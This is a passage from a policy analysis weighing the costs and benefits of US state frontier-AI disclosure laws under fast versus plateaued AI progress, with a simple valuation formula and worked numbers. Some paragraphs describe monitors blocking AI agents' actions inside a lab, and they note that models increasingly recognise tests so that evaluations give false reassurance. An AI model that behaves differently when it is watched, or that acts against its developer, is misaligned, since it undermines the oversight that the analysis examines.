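CSIS found much less agreement about which models, risks and incidents to cover. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, mainly because of its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and other differences from California's law.

| Additional law | What a large developer can reuse from SB 53 | What it has to add |
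|---|---|---|
| **New York, from 2027** | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Faster incident reports; an ownership statement at least every two years; a share of the office's costs |
| **Illinois, from 2027** | Much of the framework | A yearly independent audit |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Parts of the framework and risk assessments | More kinds of risk; reports on each model to the AI Office; incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days; records kept for 10 years |

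Small differences between the states' laws can still be a nuisance. A developer that wants to submit its summaries of risk from internal use on a schedule other than every three months needs approval from New York's office but not from Cal OES.

Some of the duplication that companies feared never happened. In October 2025, CCIA warned of a "medley of compliance burdens", citing New York's higher penalties and its different definition of catastrophic harm. New York's amendments replaced that definition with California's and cut the penalties. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which legislators in other states moved towards its mild final version once it existed.

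The two states' laws could diverge again. New York's office can add reporting requirements, and Newsom's November proposals for California would go well beyond the text the states now share.

### The case for one federal law

Many companies want Congress to preempt, or override, the state laws with a federal one. Companies would then have one set of definitions, one deadline and one office to report to, and a few large states could no longer set policy for the whole country. Richardson and Tanenblatt point out that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted at least 145.

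But few of those laws concern frontier models. Of the state bills that CSIS compared, only California's, New York's and Illinois's had become law by June 2026. The problems that Richardson and Tanenblatt describe come largely from rules on other uses of AI, such as hiring tools, where states define the same terms differently.

Congress has so far left the state laws in place. In 2025 it considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting some federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development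 for three years. Support for that approach seems to have weakened since, because none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

On cost alone, the case for preemption is fairly weak at the moment. Replacing the California and New York laws with a similar federal one would save companies some duplicate filings, legal advice and New York's fee. The June draft kept the state laws' core duties, so companies would still have had to do most of the work. Preemption would save much more if states began to require different audits or safety standards. Congress could also save companies more by overriding the state laws without replacing them, but then the states would stop receiving the information.

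### How costs change with the pace of progress

Some of a developer's costs, such as maintaining its framework, don't depend on how many models it releases. But it must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, so its total costs rise when it releases models more often.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fixed work takes 1,000 hours a year and each report takes 200. A company that released two models would spend 1,400 hours, or about $141,000 at the lawyers' wage. With ten models it would spend 3,000 hours, or about $302,000. Its total cost would roughly double, but its cost per model would fall by more than half.

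The real increase might be smaller, because engineers can reuse tests from one model to the next. A developer that trains efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold could also release more models without writing more reports.

Delays also hurt developers more when progress is rapid. A week's delay uses up about 2% of a model's time as market leader if that lead would last a year, but about 8% if a better model would replace it after three months. Developers may also need to revise their frameworks more often and justify each change.

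If progress levelled off, developers might release fewer new models and could copy more of each report from the last one, but it is unclear how far their costs would fall. California's assessment of its privacy rules assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified estimate by a language model, says that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,200 to 1,600 hours in later years, about 57% of its first-year figure.

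The industry's total cost could rise even if each company spent less, because wider use of AI could push more developers over the revenue threshold and lead to more incident reports. California and New York would still need staff ready to receive reports, even in a year when none arrived.

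## How costs and benefits compare if progress speeds up or levels off

The laws seem to cost the largest developers little, so they could be worth having even if their benefits are modest. How large the benefits must be depends on how much harm AI might do, which depends partly on how fast AI progresses.

### The test as a formula

A measure is trajectory-neutral if the harm it prevents in a given year outweighs its cost, whether AI progress continues, speeds up or levels off.

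A weaker claim is that the measure is a good bet. If p is the probability of a plateau, the measure has a positive expected value when:

p × (V − C on a plateau) + (1 − p) × (V − C under fast progress) > 0

For a disclosure law, a simple estimate of the yearly value is:

V = q × r × L

Here q is the chance that a year's reports change an important decision, r is the share of harm the new decision avoids, and L is the expected harm at stake that year. For example, a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster makes L $50 billion. If the reports lead only to decisions officials would have made anyway, q is zero and the law has no value, however large L is.

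The formula leaves out some benefits. For instance, a reassuring report might lead legislators to drop an expensive rule, which would save money without preventing any harm. The formula also assumes that the new decision is better than the old one.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose ten large developers each spend $3 million a year on compliance, or $30 million in total. That is almost three times the highest paperwork estimate above, which leaves some room for extra testing or an audit. Suppose also that L is $1 billion on a plateau and $50 billion under fast progress. The laws then break even if q × r is 3% on a plateau ($30 million divided by $1 billion) but only 0.06% under fast progress.

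Suppose that compliance work also delays one product line, with sales of $5 billion a year, by a week. The delay would cost at most a week's sales, or $96 million, and probably less, because some customers would buy a week later.

| Yearly cost | Break-even q × r on a plateau | Break-even q × r under fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance only, $30 million** | 3% | 0.06% |
| **Compliance and a week's delay, $126 million** | 12.6% | 0.25% |

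These percentages are easier to judge with r fixed, so suppose each changed decision avoids a tenth of the harm. On a plateau with no delay, the reports would have to change a decision in about three years out of ten for the law to break even. With the delay, q would have to be 126%, so the law would lose money even if its reports changed a decision every year. Under fast progress with the same delay, one changed decision every 40 years would be enough.

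If progress levels off, whether the laws are worth having therefore depends mostly on indirect costs. Tripling every firm's compliance spending to $9 million would add $60 million in total, which is less than the possible cost of delaying that one product line by a week. The current laws may cause no such delay, but a law that seemed worth having whether progress speeds up or levels off could stop being so if legislators later added an approval step.

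If progress is fast, the result is less sensitive to cost. If the delayed product line had sales of $50 billion, the total cost could reach $992 million, but the law would still break even at a q × r of about 2%.

The weaker test is much easier to pass. If q × r is 2% and there is no delay, the law loses $10 million a year if progress levels off and gains $970 million a year if progress is fast. Its expected benefits then exceed its expected costs unless the probability of a plateau is above about 99%. On these numbers, someone who thought a plateau very likely could reasonably support the law, but it would not be trajectory-neutral.

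The laws' first year provides too little evidence to determine q. Even if q were 30%, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no changed decision in any one year. The lack of a clear example in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the laws fail the test, and no evidence that they pass.

Under fast progress, the bar is also so low that almost any measure aimed at catastrophe would clear it, including much stricter ones. A $1 billion inspection programme, for example, would only have to prevent 2% of a $50 billion expected harm to cover its cost. Disclosure that passes this test is better than doing nothing, but a stronger law might be better still.

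### How fast AI was progressing in late 2026

The evidence from late 2026 points to fast AI progress, probably faster than a few years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change came around the time developers began relying more on reinforcement learning and building reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

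The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed an acceleration, but those three drew heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, where a computer can easily check answers. Scores rose at a steady rate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

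Ordinary work is harder to automate than scores on Epoch AI's index might suggest. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. This is a reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its test scores, but it doesn't suggest that progress has stopped.

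The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

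Doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Given the uncertainty about the measurements, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
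2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as time to have them. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sustaining the faster pace therefore takes more help over time, and Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

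Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR has found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and the second step assumes equal importance only for convenience. If the calculation is roughly right, though, progress could speed up further as better models do more of the research. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

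A plateau is still possible, and Bengio and colleagues name shortages of data or energy as possible causes. The evidence above makes a plateau less likely in the near future, but is little help in predicting whether progress will level off in 2029.

### If progress stays fast

Fast progress raises L, the harm at stake, but it also shortens the time each report is useful. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on the day it releases a model, reports it 15 days later, and officials respond 45 days after that. The response is then in place for 84% of the model's time on the market if the developer replaces the model after a year, but only a third if the developer replaces it after 90 days.

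In this example, fast progress makes the report about 60% less useful, which is a small reduction compared with the fiftyfold increase in L in the worked example. The reduction could be smaller if the next model has the same flaw. But the report could be useless if the danger arises before the model reaches the market.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. The post recommends that companies disclose how they decide whether to build a more powerful model, what dangerous capabilities they find, and how they limit the risks of internal use. It does not ask them to publish everything, since publishing some details would weaken security.

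SB 53 places some duties on developers' internal use of their models, but the private summaries they send to California's Office of Emergency Services don't have to include the figures that would best show whether AI research is accelerating.

Anthropic voluntarily published some of those figures on 17 September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

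| | What Anthropic published | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's share of AI research** | Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | No duty to measure it; a private risk summary might mention it |
| **Oversight of AI agents** | In August, a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions | Description of internal-use risks in the framework; reports of critical safety incidents |
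| **Division of computing power** | In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of research computing and AI-driven research about 12% | None |

Anthropic based the 26% figure on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI "leads" when it does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

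To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Because the company's product was judging its own contribution, people would need to check a sample of the ratings before anyone relied on the exact percentage. But even a large error would not account for a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

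A change that fast is a good argument for frequent reports, because a similar jump could happen between California's yearly public summaries. The quarterly confidential summaries would be frequent enough to show it if the law required developers to include the measurement.

Much of what the oversight systems catch falls below the legal threshold for an incident. The first system blocked 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in a month, or over 20,000 actions. A blocked action injures nobody, so it could qualify as a critical safety incident only under SB 53's deception clause. A second system reviews agents' completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine about 50. An official who saw only formal incident reports would miss almost all of this activity and would not know how little of it people check.

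The computing figures are the least informative. They cover only one week, and Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less computing power than training a model, so the 6% figure does not measure its whole safety effort. But the company also says that computing power is one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If several developers published these figures regularly, outsiders could see whether one of them was suddenly moving resources into automated research.

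Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check these measurements. Until they do, the public has only measurements that one company publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing at any time.

Anthropic also told investors, in its filing to sell shares, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. SB 53 would not have required it to tell the public this at the time. Cotra compared METR's findings with the definition of the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company had probably crossed it already.

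### If progress levels off

AI could keep spreading even if its capabilities plateaued. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, but thought that under 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America used AI. Businesses could also give the same models more responsibility, for example by connecting them to payment systems or industrial equipment. The number of harmful events could therefore keep rising for years after the models stopped improving.

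But many of those events would be too small for these laws to cover. A thousand frauds that cost $1 million each add up to $1 billion, yet each would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. If only a tenth of the $1 billion at stake in the worked example came from harms the law covers, the break-even q × r on a plateau would rise from 3% to 30%. With a week's delay it would be 126%, so the law could not break even.

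If progress levels off, the state laws would probably produce few incident reports because their definitions are narrow. The EU's measure is more likely to be useful in that case because its lower threshold covers more ordinary harm, but it could also create more reports to read.

If equally capable models also spread below the compute threshold, disclosures from the largest developers would describe a shrinking share of the risk.

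A plateau would still improve some things. A report on a model that stays in use for five years is worth more than one on a model used for only three months. Officials would have time to learn what a good report looks like. Compliance might also get cheaper. If each firm's cost fell by half to $1.5 million, the break-even q × r on a plateau would fall from 3% to 1.5%.

A plateau would also strengthen the case for rules that tell companies what to do, because regulators could write detailed technical standards without expecting them to be obsolete within a year. Disclosure might still be better than nothing, but it would be harder to justify choosing it over such rules.

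### Telling a real plateau from an apparent one

Knowing that progress had levelled off would help officials adjust the laws, but public information could easily mislead them. Test scores flatten when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, even if the models keep improving in other ways. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR assessment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

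Progress can also appear to level off when companies keep their best models to themselves. If a company kept building better models but stopped releasing them, it would also stop publishing transparency reports under SB 53, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that its progress had slowed.

Developers have better evidence in their internal records. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training (lower is better). He suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, noting that developers rarely share this kind of data.

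Loss can also mislead, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. It would have shown a plateau across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their capability scores rose. But someone who looked only at test scores in mathematics and programming might miss a slowdown in everything else.

Several indicators together would be more reliable. If loss, test scores on new tasks, results on real work and AI's share of research all stopped improving at several companies, a real plateau would be the best explanation. If public scores flattened while AI's share of research kept rising, officials should be much more doubtful that progress had levelled off. The three measures don't require developers to report any of these indicators in a common form, so they would help officials only a little in identifying a plateau.

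Even with good data, it would take time to tell whether progress had sped up or leveled off. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before the first reasoning models, and warns that this was too little to detect a change in the trend with much confidence. A slowdown would be just as hard to confirm in its first year. Legislators who repealed the laws after a few disappointing releases could therefore lose the companies' disclosures and incident reports just as progress resumed.

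### False reassurance

Disclosure can also make decisions worse. An official who reads that a model's risk is low may cancel an inspection or postpone a law, and if the report is wrong, the harm may grow. The formula can include this:

V = (q × r − m × h) × L

Here m is the chance that a year's reports mislead someone into a worse decision, and h is the harm that decision adds, as a share of L. If q × r is 2% and m × h is 1%, misleading reports cancel half the benefit. If m × h is 3%, the law does a net $10 million of harm a year if progress levels off and $500 million if it speeds up, excluding compliance costs.

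A cheap law could be worse if progress is fast than if it levels off, mainly because it could produce bad information. Higher stakes increase the harm from bad information in the same proportion as the value of good information.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized its weak staff survey. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A reader who accepted that argument would have been looking for full automation and might have missed the acceleration that METR reported in November.

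The problem is likely to get worse as models more often recognise when someone is testing them. A developer can then honestly publish a reassuring result that does not hold in real use. SB 53's ban on false statements does little to prevent this mistake, because the developer believes what it writes.

Disclosure laws are not to blame for all false reassurance, however. Without them, officials would still read companies' blog posts and voluntary reports, which can be just as misleading and carry fewer penalties. There is also little sign that the first year's disclosures made officials complacent, since California, Congress and the Commission all moved towards closer supervision during 2026. The risk of complacency may be greater in a quiet year, when companies could publish several reassuring reports and no public incident would contradict them.

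Independent review should reduce m, the chance of being misled, if reviewers can see the evidence. Requiring companies to describe what they did not test and how uncertain they are should also reduce it. The table of redacted evidence that METR published with its Anthropic study similarly made it harder for readers to mistake a partial account for a complete one.

### Who thinks disclosure suits any pace

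The clearest support for disclosure at any pace of AI progress comes from people who otherwise disagree widely about AI's future. In November 2025, they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and to improve very rapidly once it automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slower change, like the spread of electricity or the internet.

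Both groups want governments to require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. They also agree that information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results should reach the public quickly, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. According to the essay, transparency is beneficial "in a variety of worldviews", even if AI never improves itself or matches the best human experts at nearly all tasks.

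Their agreement is good evidence that the case for transparency does not depend on believing that superintelligence is imminent, but it is weaker evidence for these particular laws. The essay also calls for regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. SB 53 does not require audits, and its incident reports go to a state office instead of the public. The essay does not estimate what any of this would cost.

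Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving and, in the long run, perhaps to automate most mental work, but they think slow adoption and the need for real-world feedback will limit its effects. The two groups therefore do not quite disagree about whether progress will level off. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for transparency and incident reporting is better evidence that the laws are worth having if change is gradual than if capabilities stop improving.

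John Bailey, writing for AEI in October 2026, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument for disclosure is strong if progress is fast but weaker if it levels off, because detailed rules could then catch up.

Others think that rapid progress makes disclosure inadequate. Anthropic, which had supported the state laws, argued in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases, and wants developers to publish regular risk reports and have independent evaluators review them. Its proposal would lower the compute threshold and limit the rules to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

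Anthropic has commercial interests in how Congress writes such rules, but its argument fits the worked example. Suppose disclosure alone achieves a q × r of 0.5%, and a stricter rule requiring audits, at $2 million per firm, raises it to 1%. If progress is fast and $50 billion is at stake, the audits add $250 million in value for a total cost of $20 million. If progress levels off and $1 billion is at stake, they add only $5 million for the same cost, so they would not be worth the money.

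Sceptics of frontier regulation put more weight on how people use AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate AI applications within their own borders and already do. Controlling the development of more capable systems is harder, because the frontier is global and the usual regulatory methods work less well there. A disclosure law avoids some of this difficulty because it requires developers to report information without controlling what they build, but a state still cannot compel reports from a foreign developer that stays out of its market.

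In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage risk alone. This argument would become stronger if AI progress leveled off. A hospital regulator would know more than a model's developer about a dangerous mistake in a ward, and could act on it without waiting for a frontier AI law.

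Developers' reports can still be useful despite Howell's argument. If the same model caused trouble at both hospitals and banks, each regulator might see only a few unexplained failures. The developer could look for a common cause in the model, and its report would help both regulators, but only if the law required reports of failures that had not yet killed anybody.
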